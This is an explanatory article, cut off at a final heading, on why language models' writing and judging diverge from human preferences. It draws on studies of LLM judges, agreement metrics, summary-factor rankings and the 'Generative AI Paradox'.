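# Why Language Models Can Judge Text Like People Yet Write It Differently, and the Reverse

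## How a next-token predictor writes and how it judges

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are units of text such as short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. Developers train the network by next-token prediction. They run it over a large body of existing text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually comes next gets a high probability. People then use the trained model to generate text or evaluate it. To generate text, the model draws tokens one after another from its own predictions. To evaluate text, it receives one or two finished texts and predicts the tokens of a verdict, such as a score out of five or "A is better".

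Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace them with a language model (an "LLM judge") and use its verdicts to rank or train other models. This only makes sense if the verdicts follow human judgement. Experiments since 2023 have found that a model can match people closely when writing but poorly when judging, or the reverse, depending on the task and the model. This is odd because a model writes and judges by nearly the same mechanism.

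### The training loss and the chain rule

Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the tokens of a document. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the standard training loss as the average negative log-probability of the next token:

L = − average over documents of (1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

The bar means "given", so p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. A token to which the model assigned probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. With natural logarithms, a token assigned probability 0.5 adds 0.69 and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most.

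The chain rule of probability turns these single predictions into a probability for a whole text, its likelihood:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a text opens with "They owe money", each word is one token, and the model gives the words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 in turn. The likelihood of the opening is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, −1.61 − 0.69 − 0.92 = −3.22. The loss per token is this log-likelihood with its sign flipped, divided by the number of tokens, which gives 3.22 / 3 = 1.07. Lowering the loss therefore amounts to raising the likelihood of whole documents, as Cao and Vempala point out, if we ignore how much computation the predictions take.

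During this first stage of training, the tokens before each prediction always come from the training text. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) contrasts this with generation, where the model repeatedly samples from its learned distribution and its own earlier tokens become part of the input.

### Three ways to get something out of the model

*Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes an example post from a Reddit advice forum. The poster has moved back to a home town in the American Midwest, tried to set up a gas supply, and learned of a 500-dollar debt for a college house left in 2012. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote two summaries of the post. One is 93 words long and mentions, among other things, that the poster is new to Reddit. The other is 61 words long and covers only the debt and what to do about it.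 Human raters preferred the shorter one. In what follows, x is the post and y is a summary.

To have the model write, one puts the post and an instruction to summarise it into the context, which is the text the model conditions on. The model gives a probability for every possible first token; the software draws one, appends it to the context and repeats the step until the summary ends. The chance of getting one particular summary is again a product, which Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, write as

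p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and higher values give unlikely tokens a greater chance.

To judge the summaries, the model is given a prompt containing the post, the long summary labeled A, the short one labeled B, and a question about which is better. The output is still a distribution over next tokens, p(verdict | x, y), where y now stands for the pair. If "A" gets 0.3 and "B" gets 0.7, the verdict is B, and the 0.7 can serve as a graded score. Zhang and colleagues did this with solutions to mathematics problems. They added the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, so that the decision is, in their phrase, "just another token". They trained their models further for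 this task, whereas "LLM judge" usually refers to a model that is only prompted.

Many judges also write out their reasons before giving a verdict. In one version of the method of Zhang and colleagues, the model first writes a step-by-step check of the solution, and the probability of "Yes" then depends on that check as well as on the problem and the solution. They usually averaged the score over 32 separately sampled checks. Because this kind of judging includes a good deal of generation, writing and judging are different tasks that use almost the same machinery.

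The last option is to grade a summary by how likely the model would have been to write it, without asking the model a question. One feeds in the post followed by the finished summary and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the summary. The product is p(y | x), the same probability that governs writing. This score tends to favor short summaries, because each extra token usually lowers the product. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a 61-token summary would score about four billion times as high as a 93-token one, regardless of quality. A common remedy is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens.

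A model's verdict on a text can differ from the likelihood it assigns to that text. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) explains why, using examples such as "The keys to the cabinet". One can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word directly, or quote the words in a question about which word is most likely to come next and compare the two probabilities after the question. A model that did the second task perfectly would give identical numbers both ways. The six models tested did not, and the direct comparison generally did as well as the question or better. The models date from 2022 and earlier and several are small, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems. But for current systems too, answering a question about a text is a further task, which they can fail in its own ways. *Predictions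 from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) makes a related case with five ways of extracting a multiple-choice answer from a model, including free generation, scoring the full answer text and scoring only its label.

With the weights fixed, the difference between writing a text and judging it lies in the context. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing that context. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model without instruction tuning, write the first 100 tokens of poems about 1,089 animals or pairs of animals. They then fed each poem back in twice, once after a reworded request to write it and once after a request to rate it, and recorded the probability of every token. The reworded writing request shifted the average token's probability by 0.010, and the rating request shifted it by 0.034.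 With four writing prompts and three rating prompts, the ratio between the two shifts fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, which suggests that the first pair of writing prompts had been unusually close in wording. The gap also appeared in four other models, three of them instruction-tuned. The researchers never had the model produce a rating, so the study leaves open whether its ratings would have been any good.

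### What post-training adds

A model trained only to predict the next token continues text and does not reliably follow requests. The Llama model in the poem experiment tended not to produce a poem until the prompt imitated a conversation between a user and an assistant. Developers fix this in post-training, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes as modifying a next-token predictor for useful tasks. Instruction tuning applies the next-token loss to pairs of a request and a good response, counting only the tokens of the response. To train on human preferences, developers use a reward model, a network that gives a text a single score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs at OpenAI by showing people two summaries of a Reddit post, recording which one they chose, and training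 the network on the loss −log σ(r₁ − r₂). Here r₁ is the score of the chosen summary, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scores of 2 and 1 give σ(1) = 0.73, a predicted 73% chance that a person picks the summary that scored 2. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the writing model so that its summaries earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, uses the human comparisons to adjust the writing model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model.

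### How researchers measure the match with people

For the writing role, people rate what the model wrote. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers compare each model summary with the one written by the post's own author. Labelers preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human feedback, 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human summaries, 43% of the time. Length can account for part of such a lead. When the researchers controlled for it, the preference for the feedback-trained models fell by about 5%, but labelers still preferred the summaries from the larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion weights, about 65% of the time.

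To evaluate a model as a judge, researchers compare its verdicts on a set of texts with human verdicts. The simplest measure is percentage agreement. If a person and a model each label ten summaries good or bad and give eight the same label, they agree 80% of the time. However, two raters can agree often by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

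where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement one would expect by chance. Say the person and the model each call five of the ten summaries good. Chance alone would then produce agreement half the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), and 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. Now say each of them calls nine summaries good and one bad, but they pick a different bad one. They still agree on eight out of ten. Chance would have produced 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, though, and kappa comes out at −0.11, slightly worse than luck.

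Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely in real data. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) found 79% agreement between people and the two models that matched them best, but kappa between people and models was only 0.34 to 0.44. A review of medical uses, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found higher figures, with a median agreement with experts of 83% across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across 10. Agreement rates in that review ranged from 66% to 96%, so the median is a poor guide to any single judge.

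Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items, whether or not the scores match exactly. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Suppose people rank four summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and a model swaps the last two. The two orderings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one. Kendall's tau, in its basic form, is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs: (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the distance between each item's two ranks and gives 0.8 for the same data, so tau and rho values are not directly comparable.

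A judge can also have a high rank correlation with human graders and still give scores far from theirs. If it marks every summary two points lower than people do, the ordering is perfect but none of the scores match. A judge that is stricter by a constant amount can therefore fail answers that people would pass. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics side by side.

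People disagree with one another too, so all of these numbers should be compared with how much people agree. In the summary experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. A judge that agreed with one of those researchers 75% of the time would do about as well as a colleague. In *Judge's Verdict*, the average kappa between two people was 0.801, and the models that passed its test for human-like judging scored between 0.781 and 0.816.

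The two roles are also hard to compare, because a win rate of 61% against human summaries and a kappa of 0.6 with human raters measure different things. A fair comparison needs one measure that applies to both. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with the gas bill, built one for summaries and found that models followed human priorities far better when judging than when writing, despite both being "fundamentally next-token prediction tasks". Both roles use the same weights and the same kind of prediction, so why would one match people better than the other?

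## Summaries: models that judge like people and write differently

Oh and colleagues compare how a model judges and how it writes by identifying which features of a text go with its being preferred. When people choose between two summaries of a Reddit post, for example, they tend to pick the one that keeps the post's purpose and avoid the one full of words that aren't in the post. The researchers' method, PROFILE, ranks such features by importance for people, for a model when it judges and for the same model when it writes, and then compares the rankings. They first described it in 2024, and the version they presented in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, has the same correlations for summaries.

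### From pairs of summaries to a factor score

The human choices come from the Reddit comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. Oh and colleagues left out the ties and measured ten features, or factors, of every summary:

- A simple program counts the words (length) and works out the share of words that do not occur in the post (novel words).
- UniEval, a model that other researchers trained to rate text, scores fluency and coherence between 0 and 1.
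- GPT-4o splits each text into "atomic facts", statements too small to divide further. From these come the number of facts, the share of the post's facts that the summary includes (source coverage), the share of the summary's facts that do not match the post (hallucination) and the share that stray from the post's main subject (off focus).
- GPT-4o also labels whether the summary has the same intent as the post, yes or no, and whether it is as formal or informal as the post, with a middle label for a partial match.

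The researchers next needed to establish which of two summaries a model prefers. To test judging, they showed the model pairs from the human data and asked whether one summary was better or the two tied. Writing doesn't involve choosing between two summaries. One could compare the probabilities a model assigns to different summaries, but outsiders often cannot get these for closed models such as GPT-4o. The researchers therefore asked each model to write five summaries of a post, one for each score from 1 to 5. In any pair of these, they counted the summary with the higher target score as the one the model prefers. "Preference" is a convention here, and they grant that models may not have preferences in the way people do.

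The factor score then counts pairs:

factor score = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (agreeing pairs + disagreeing pairs + ties)

A pair agrees if the preferred summary has more of the factor, and disagrees if it has less. For a post about a couple with scabies whose roommate refuses treatment, GPT-4o's five summaries are 32, 44, 56, 72 and 79 words long, in order from score 1 to score 5. Five summaries make ten pairs, and in all ten the higher-scored summary is longer, so the length score for this post is (10 − 0) / 10 = 1. If the two longest summaries swapped scores, one pair would disagree and the length score would be (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

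Ties pull a score toward zero. For example, whether a summary mentions the couple's ages is not one of the ten features, but it can be scored the same way. The three highest-scored summaries mention the ages and the other two do not, so six of the ten pairs agree, four tie, and the score is 6 / 10 = 0.6.

One can rank the ten factors by score, once for people and once for a model. Kendall's tau then measures how closely the two rankings agree by comparing the order of the factors in each of the 45 pairs.

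### Six models in both roles

The study reports tau for six models: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of Tulu 2.5, an open model with 13 billion weights. The Tulu developers trained one version by reinforcement learning against a reward model with 13 billion weights, and the other against a reward model with 70 billion. The last column gives the share of summary pairs on which the model, as judge, picked the same summary as the human labeler.

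| Model | Tau when writing | Tau when judging | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.156 | 0.822 | 78.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.289 | 0.778 | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.111 | 0.733 | 70.5% |
| Tulu 2.5 (70B reward model) | 0.111 | 0.644 | 52.0% |
| Tulu 2.5 (13B reward model) | −0.156 | 0.511 | 51.6% |
| Mixtral | 0.200 | 0.244 | 52.6% |

All six models have a higher tau when judging than when writing. When writing, GPT-4o put 26 of the 45 factor pairs in the human order (tau 0.156), little better than the 22 or 23 expected from a random ranking. When judging, it put 41 in the human order (tau 0.822). Only Mixtral lacks a large gap, with 27 pairs in the human order when writing and 28 when judging. The published factor scores also cover GPT-3.5 and a third Tulu model, trained with direct preference optimisation. Tau calculated from those scores is 0.20 for writing and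 0.78 for judging in GPT-3.5, and 0.11 and 0.56 in the Tulu model. This pattern is the opposite of the better-known claim that models write better than they understand.

GPT-4o's factor scores show where its two rankings part:

| Factor | People | GPT-4o judging | GPT-4o writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same intent as the post | 0.596 | 0.626 | 0.142 |
| Same formality as the post | 0.594 | 0.770 | 0.169 |
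| Number of facts | 0.328 | 0.362 | 0.844 |
| Source coverage | 0.274 | 0.339 | 0.779 |
| Length | 0.257 | 0.386 | 0.976 |
| Coherence | 0.180 | 0.258 | 0.492 |
| Off focus | 0.050 | −0.005 | −0.034 |
| Hallucination | −0.037 | −0.106 | 0.058 |
| Fluency | −0.072 | −0.033 | −0.012 |
| Novel words | −0.167 | −0.213 | 0.508 |

As a judge, GPT-4o puts four pairs in the wrong order, but the human scores in each pair are close, differing by at most 0.071. For example, it ranks formality above intent, where the human scores differ by 0.002.

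When writing, GPT-4o orders 19 pairs of factors differently from people, and most of these pairs are not close. Eight arise because intent and formality, the two factors that matter most to people, rank below the number of facts, source coverage, length and coherence. Six more arise because new words rank above factors that people put higher. People tended to reject summaries with many new words, and so did GPT-4o when judging, but the summaries it wrote for high scores contained more new words than those it wrote for low scores.

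### The preference for length

Length is the top factor in writing for all eight models on the summary task, with scores from 0.472 for GPT-3.5 to 0.995 for Llama. (For GPT-4o, the text of the 2024 version gives 0.978, but its table and the later version both have 0.976.)

People's score of 0.257 means that they chose the longer summary in about 63% of pairs, so they like some length too. GPT-4o's score of 0.976 means that the summary with the higher target score was the longer one in about 98% of pairs. Oh and colleagues found that when people preferred the summary with the lower target score, it was often because the other one had extra length and detail, while the shorter one usually conveyed the main point as well. When two summaries had similar content, people tended to choose the more informal one, which might say "gotten back together" rather than "renewed romantic connection".

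The researchers ran the same analysis on two other tasks. In one, models reply to posts on a Reddit forum for academics. In the other, they answer questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five" using reference documents. GPT-4o's length scores for the three tasks are as follows.

| Task | People | GPT-4o judging | GPT-4o writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.257 | 0.386 | 0.976 |
| Replies to academics | 0.151 | 0.072 | 0.964 |
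| Answers from documents | 0.092 | 0.048 | 0.965 |

The weight of length in GPT-4o's judgments falls from task to task, as it does in people's, but its weight in GPT-4o's writing hardly changes, even though the prompt for the academic replies described a good response as "concise and efficient". In a small test of judging only, on 100 mathematics problems, length had a slightly negative score of −0.050.

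On these two tasks, the stronger models also follow people more closely in judging than in writing. On the academic replies, tau rises from 0.556 in writing to 0.944 in judging for GPT-4o, from 0.444 to 0.889 for Gemini, and from 0.50 to 0.722 for Llama. On the answers from documents, all three models have a tau of 0.60 in writing, which rises in judging to 0.778 for GPT-4o, 0.822 for Gemini, and 0.689 for Llama.

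The writing values are much higher here than for summaries. This may be partly because people also rank length higher, fourth of nine factors for the replies and second of ten for the answers, so a model that puts length first when writing gets fewer pairs wrong.

Mixtral shows the reverse on both tasks, with a lower tau in judging than in writing. Its tau is 0.556 in judging against 0.667 in writing for the replies, and −0.200 against 0.778 for the answers from documents. The second reversal is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Nine of the ten factor scores behind the −0.200 lie between −0.05 and 0.05, so a small change in the sample could reorder them. GPT-3.5 also has a slightly lower tau in judging than in writing on that task, 0.378 against 0.467.

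The published factor scores for answering from documents seem to contain an error. As printed, all three Tulu models give length much weight when judging and little when writing, which is the opposite of the other models and of their own scores on the other two tasks. For the two models trained with reinforcement learning, the judging column gives the tau published for writing, and vice versa, so the headings were most likely swapped. For the third model, neither column gives a published tau, so the cause is less clear.

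### Is the reward model to blame?

Oh and colleagues infer that the gap does not stem from the reward models used to train the Tulu models. If a reward model favors the wrong factors, a model trained on its scores to write will learn to favor them too. They therefore ranked the ten factors for the two reward models as well, on the summary task. Both reward models came closer to the human ranking than the Tulu models trained on them did, whether those models were writing or judging, and the larger reward model came closer than the smaller one.

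The comparison covers two reward models and one task, and it appears only in the 2024 version. A reward model could also still contribute, since its good result concerns only how it judges finished texts. It can rank the factors much as people do and still score longer texts slightly higher on average, and reinforcement learning can then lead a model to write much longer texts. The researchers similarly warn in their discussion that training on a single overall score can produce overlong texts that look well aligned.

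### Using the judge to correct the writer

If a model's judgments are closer to people's than its writing is, those judgments might help improve its writing. Oh and colleagues tested this on 100 posts. A model wrote two summaries of each post, GPT-4o chose the better one and explained its choice, and the writing model used the explanation to produce an improved summary. In two control conditions, the writing model revised without feedback, either combining the two summaries into a new one or revising each separately.

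The researchers scored the revisions by treating every revised summary as preferred to its original. They computed factor scores from these pairs, then calculated tau between those scores and the human factor scores. Tau describes the direction of the revisions, so a positive value means that they mostly added what people value.

| Writing model | With GPT-4o's feedback | One summary from two, no feedback | Each revised alone, no feedback |
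|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.20 | −0.29 | −0.42 |
| Tulu 2.5 (70B reward model) | 0.16 | −0.29 | −0.24 |

The largest gain is in the first row, the only one in which a model helps itself. Some of GPT-4o's criticism contradicted its own habits. In one case it criticized one of its own summaries for "unnecessary specifics" such as exact ages, the kind of detail that distinguished its high-scored summaries of the scabies post.

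The feedback may not be the only reason the revisions moved toward human priorities. The prompt for revising with feedback also included the instruction that a summary should serve the same purpose and convey the same key information as the post. The printed prompts for the two control conditions lack that instruction. Since intent is the factor people value most, the instruction could have caused the shift on its own. The experiment also covers only one round of revision, and over many rounds a writer can drift toward whatever its judge overrates.

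One of the researchers read 30 of GPT-4o's explanations. Intent came up in 20, source coverage in 15, the number of facts in 12 and length in 10. None mentioned formality, the factor that GPT-4o's verdicts followed most closely, with a score of 0.770. A writer that relies on such explanations would therefore not learn about the link between formality and the verdicts.

The 2025 version adds a training experiment. The Tulu model with the larger reward model wrote summaries for scores 1 to 5, compared them in pairs, and re-ranked them by how often each won. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 4,000 examples with the new ranks and tested it on 500 other posts. Tau in writing rose from 0.111 to 0.156. They call this a significant improvement, but it means only that 26 of 45 factor pairs matched the human order instead of 25. Fine-tuning on summaries that people had preferred lowered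 tau to −0.111, or 20 of 45 pairs. This puzzling result suggests that the writing score may depend on more than how well a model has learned what people like.

The rankings can also help correct a judge. In the 2024 version, Oh and colleagues added a sentence to the judging prompt about a factor that the model weighted more heavily than people did. Over 200 pairs, the Tulu model's agreement with the smaller reward model rose from 52.9% to 57.8%, or about ten pairs. Mixtral's rose from 65.1% to 66.4%, or fewer than three pairs. A sentence about an unrelated factor changed each figure by less than one point. Mixtral's starting figure of 65.1% is odd, because its agreement in the main experiment was only 52.6%, and a sample of 200 pairs would rarely differ that much by chance.

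### How much of the gap comes from the design

Oh and colleagues calculate a factor's score slightly differently for writing and judging. For writing, they keep pairs that tie on the factor in the denominator, which lowers the score. They remove those pairs before calculating the judging score. The mention of ages in the scabies summaries, for example, scores 6 / 10 = 0.6 under the writing rule and 6 / 6 = 1 under the judging rule, because the four ties drop out.

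The tie rule matters most for intent and formality, because each has only two or three labels. Five summaries of one post by the same model will often share a label, so most pairs tie and the writing score stays near zero. By contrast, summaries almost never tie on length. The tie rule therefore lowers the writing scores of the two factors that rank highest for people, whose scores presumably follow the judging rule because they also come from comparisons.

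As a rough estimate, suppose the rule is responsible for all eight pairs in which GPT-4o, as a writer, ranked intent or formality below the number of facts, coverage, length or coherence. Reversing those pairs would put 34 of the 45 pairs in the human order and raise tau to 0.51. That would close more than half of the distance to 0.822, but a clear gap would remain.

Some of the ten factors are also correlated. In the models' summaries, length rises with the number of facts, and the number of facts rises with source coverage. The models' tendency to write more is enough to raise all three above intent and formality, which produces six misordered pairs.

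#### Different texts for the two roles

People and the LLM judge compare the same summaries, but the writer's scores come from five summaries of its own, which may differ from one another in ways the shared summaries don't. For example, if the summaries in the human data are all fairly short, they are little evidence of how people would choose between a 32-word summary and a 79-word one.

Oh and colleagues had people compare some of the models' own summaries. They used 30 posts, with three pairs of summaries per post from each model, and three crowd workers chose the better summary in each pair. The majority preferred the summary the model had written for the higher score in 75.6% of pairs for Llama, 72.2% for GPT-4o, 68.9% for Gemini, 67.8% for Mixtral and 56.7% for the Tulu model with the larger reward model.

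Despite the large gap in tau, simple agreement with people shows no consistent advantage for judging over writing. Llama's summaries followed human choices in 75.6% of pairs, while its verdicts as a judge did so in 70.5%. For Mixtral the difference is wider, at 67.8% and 52.6%. GPT-4o and Gemini do better as judges, but only by six and three points. The comparison is loose because the pairs and the people differ, and with 90 pairs per model, each writing figure could be off by about ten points either way.

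The researchers suggest that an overall choice can hide disagreement about single factors such as length. But what people appear to value may instead shift with the texts they are shown, which explains the results at least as well. GPT-4o's higher-scored summary was almost always the longer one, so if these pairs were typical, the crowd workers chose the longer summary about seven times in ten, compared with 63% of the time in the older data. If preferences do shift this way, it is unfair to judge a writer by a ranking taken from different texts.

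#### Asking for a score

The writing prompt is also unusual in asking for five versions of a summary in one reply, four of them worse than the best. Leaving things out is an easy way to make a summary worse, so a model could make the worse versions shorter without favoring long summaries in its normal work.

In one of two checks, Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o, Llama and one Tulu model write texts normally, without a target score, and compared the factors of these texts with those of texts written for target scores. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions. In all three tasks, the texts for score 5 were the most similar to normal output. For GPT-4o's summaries, similarity rose steadily from 0.791 at score 1 to 0.901 at score 5. For the Tulu model's summaries, it rose only from 0.831 to 0.863, so the check barely separates that model's good summaries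 from its bad ones. The results support treating the score-5 text as the model's ordinary writing, but give less reason to infer a preference from the difference between scores 2 and 3.

The second check used probabilities again. On 100 summary posts, the log-probability of a summary rose with its target score, with a correlation of 0.975 for Llama and 0.82 for Mixtral. This is surprising because higher-scored summaries were longer, and the study's formula adds up the token log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens, which should give longer summaries lower totals. Perhaps the researchers did divide when they ran the check, or perhaps the later summaries in a reply were easier to predict because they repeat the earlier ones. Until the reason is clear, the correlation is weak support for using the target score as a measure of preference.

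#### A high tau from a poor judge

The Tulu models have taus of 0.511 and 0.644 in judging, yet they pick the same summary as people only about 52% of the time. Tau can be this high because it depends only on the order of the factor scores, not their size. A judge that copied the human choice on one pair in ten and tossed a coin on the rest would agree with people 55% of the time. Its factor scores would be on average a tenth of the human scores, about 0.06 for intent and 0.03 for length, but in the same order, so its tau would approach 1 with enough pairs.

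The Tulu scores are much the same. With the smaller reward model, the score for intent is 0.102, compared with 0.596 for people. Some of the disagreement may come from ties, which the prompt allowed but people in these data never declare. For these models, a high tau shows that their weak preferences tend to match people's, but it isn't a good enough reason to use them as judges. The main evidence for human-like judging comes from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, which combine a high tau with agreement above 70%.

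GPT-4o has a further advantage because it also labeled six of the ten factors. If it misreads a post's intent, the error can affect both the label and its verdict, making the two seem related. In a check of 50 samples, its labels were right 43 times for intent and 46 times for formality. Intent is the most important label, but it is hard to reproduce because the study's appendix prints the same prompt for intent as for off focus, probably by mistake. Gemini and Llama labeled nothing and still reach 0.778 and 0.733 as judges, so shared errors cannot explain the whole result.

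Nobody appears to have repeated the study with models released in 2025 or 2026. The November 2025 version uses models from 2024 and earlier, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown. A repeat could resolve much of the doubt by having people and the model judge the same pairs of the model's own summaries, using the same rule for ties. If GPT-4o rejected its own longer summaries whenever people did, the gap between its judging and its writing would be hard to dispute.

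## The Generative AI Paradox: models that write well and understand less well

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to the summary study, namely that models learn to write text more readily than they learn to understand it. They start from a view of people. Someone who can write at an expert level nearly always has a basic grasp of the subject. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that for humans "understanding is a prerequisite for the ability to generate the correct text." The researchers propose that this doesn't hold for models, and they state the hypothesis as a formula:

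g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here t is a task, g is a score for generating answers to it, u is a score for understanding, and ε is a margin large enough to matter. If a person writes answers as well as the model does, we should expect that person to understand markedly better than the model. (The published formula lets one model generate and another do the understanding, but this matters only for images.)

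The hypothesis compares models with people, so a model can fit it without scoring higher on writing than on understanding. Suppose a model writes an acceptable answer 80% of the time and picks the right answer from a list 90% of the time. If people who write equally well pick the right answer 98% of the time, the model trails them by eight points in understanding. The hypothesis then holds if the gap it requires is smaller than eight points, even though the model is better at picking answers than at writing them.

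### Picking the right answer from a list

West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In the first, selective evaluation, the model answers the same question twice, once freely and once by choosing from a list. In one item, Austin has a rough day at work, goes to a bar and has a drink, and the question is why. The model wrote that he probably wanted to relax and escape the frustrations of the day. From the options "Settle down", "Go to the bar" and "Order a drink", it picked "Go to the bar", which only repeats what he did.

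The researchers ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 500 examples from each of 13 datasets between July and September 2023. The datasets cover common sense, logical inference, dialogue, reading comprehension and news summaries. Crowd workers judged whether each answer the models wrote was acceptable. They also judged the datasets' human-written reference answers, which gave a human score for generating, and took the multiple-choice tests themselves, which gave a human score for selecting.

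At least one of the two models beat people at generating but trailed them at selecting on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on 7. Across datasets, people's selecting scores also rose more steeply with their generating scores than GPT-4's did. The researchers take this as a sign that the two abilities are more closely linked in people.

Workers who saw a human answer and a GPT-4 answer side by side often preferred GPT-4's, citing its length, more elegant style and the information it contained. Those who preferred the human answer tended to cite its brevity. Crowd workers in the summary study also tended to prefer GPT-4o's longer summaries.

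#### Easy and hard wrong options

On news summaries, GPT-4 picked the correct summary 100% of the time when the wrong options were easy and 19% of the time when they were hard, while people's accuracy stayed high with both. Easy wrong options were correct answers to other items, so they were plainly off topic. To make the hard ones, the researchers replaced up to two entities in the source text, such as names, with others of the same type from the same document, then had GPT-4 write an answer based on the altered text. These answers read well but got a detail wrong.

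With three wrong options per item, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4 was right 19% of the time, and over 500 examples that shortfall would be too large to be luck. A model that only missed the altered details should score near 25%, so something seems to have biased GPT-4 toward the wrong summaries. One possible cause is that GPT-4 wrote all the wrong summaries, while a person wrote the correct one. If GPT-4 favors text that resembles its own, its score reflects that preference as well as its understanding. A fairer test would have GPT-4 write the correct summary too.

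#### Who the human in the comparison is

The hypothesis is about a person who both writes and understands, but the experiment took its human writing score from the people who wrote the reference answers and its human selecting score from crowd workers. Careless reference answers in a dataset would lower the writing score without affecting the selecting score, making it easier for a model to beat people at writing while trailing them at selecting.

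The human score for selecting is also a majority vote of three workers. If each worker were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. GPT-4's score did not come from a majority vote, and at a temperature of 1 its choices were partly random. Taking the majority of three GPT-4 answers would have made the two scores more comparable.

The two roles are also scored differently. Any acceptable written answer counts as correct, but only one option on the list does. People are scored by the same two rules, so comparing models with them is meant to account for this difference. The different rules are a good reason to include a human baseline, and not to treat the difference between a model's own writing and selecting scores as a gap in understanding.

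### Questions about the model's own text

In the second test, interrogative evaluation, the model writes a text and then answers questions about it. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends, Bob, Allen and Chris, who decide to build a house "after years of saving money and sketching designs". Bob then sketches a two-storied country house. When the researchers asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 answered that he did so once. They counted this as an error because the friends had been sketching designs for years.

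Some of these errors are debatable. It's unclear from the story which friend did the earlier sketching, or whether the earlier designs were of this house, so a human reader might also answer "once". In another story, a girl named Sara "constantly discouraged their dangerous adventures", and the researchers mark GPT-4 wrong for saying that she discouraged the treasure hunt. The researchers chose these examples by looking for simple questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so they don't show how often it fails.

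The scored version of the test uses multiple choice. For news, the model writes an article from a given summary and then picks the best summary of its article from a list. For dialogue, it writes a conversation that leads up to a given line and then picks the line that should come next. The researchers kept only texts that workers had accepted as correct. Both models made frequent errors, and people answered the same questions about the same texts more accurately. The researchers assume people would do even better on texts they had written themselves, but did not test this. The news version also reuses the options from the first test. If these included the hard options, GPT-4 could have chosen wrong summaries for the same reason as before.

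In an experiment in the appendix, by contrast, GPT-4 was often better at checking whether its texts met strict constraints than at meeting them. One constraint was to write a sentence of exactly 82 characters. Another was to write a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. GPT-4 wrote 50 texts for each of 13 kinds of constraint, then answered whether each text met its constraint. The researchers suggest that precise constraints are easy to judge but hard to write under. This experiment is closer to the summary study than the paper's main tests are, because it compares a model's writing with the same model's judgment of that writing.

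### Images

West and colleagues also had the image generator Midjourney draw pictures from captions, and had separate models pick which of two pictures matched a caption. The best of these selecting models were right about 85 to 88% of the time, compared with 93 to 100% for people. When the incorrect picture was only subtly wrong, the main selecting model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 69%. The researchers didn't ask people to draw, so they are assuming that Midjourney draws better than the average person, though the assumption is safe. Midjourney produced a matching picture for 63 to 85% of captions, which is lower than the best selecting models scored on the same four datasets. The researchers still count this as support for the paradox, because the selecting models did worse than people.

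### The explanations West and colleagues offer

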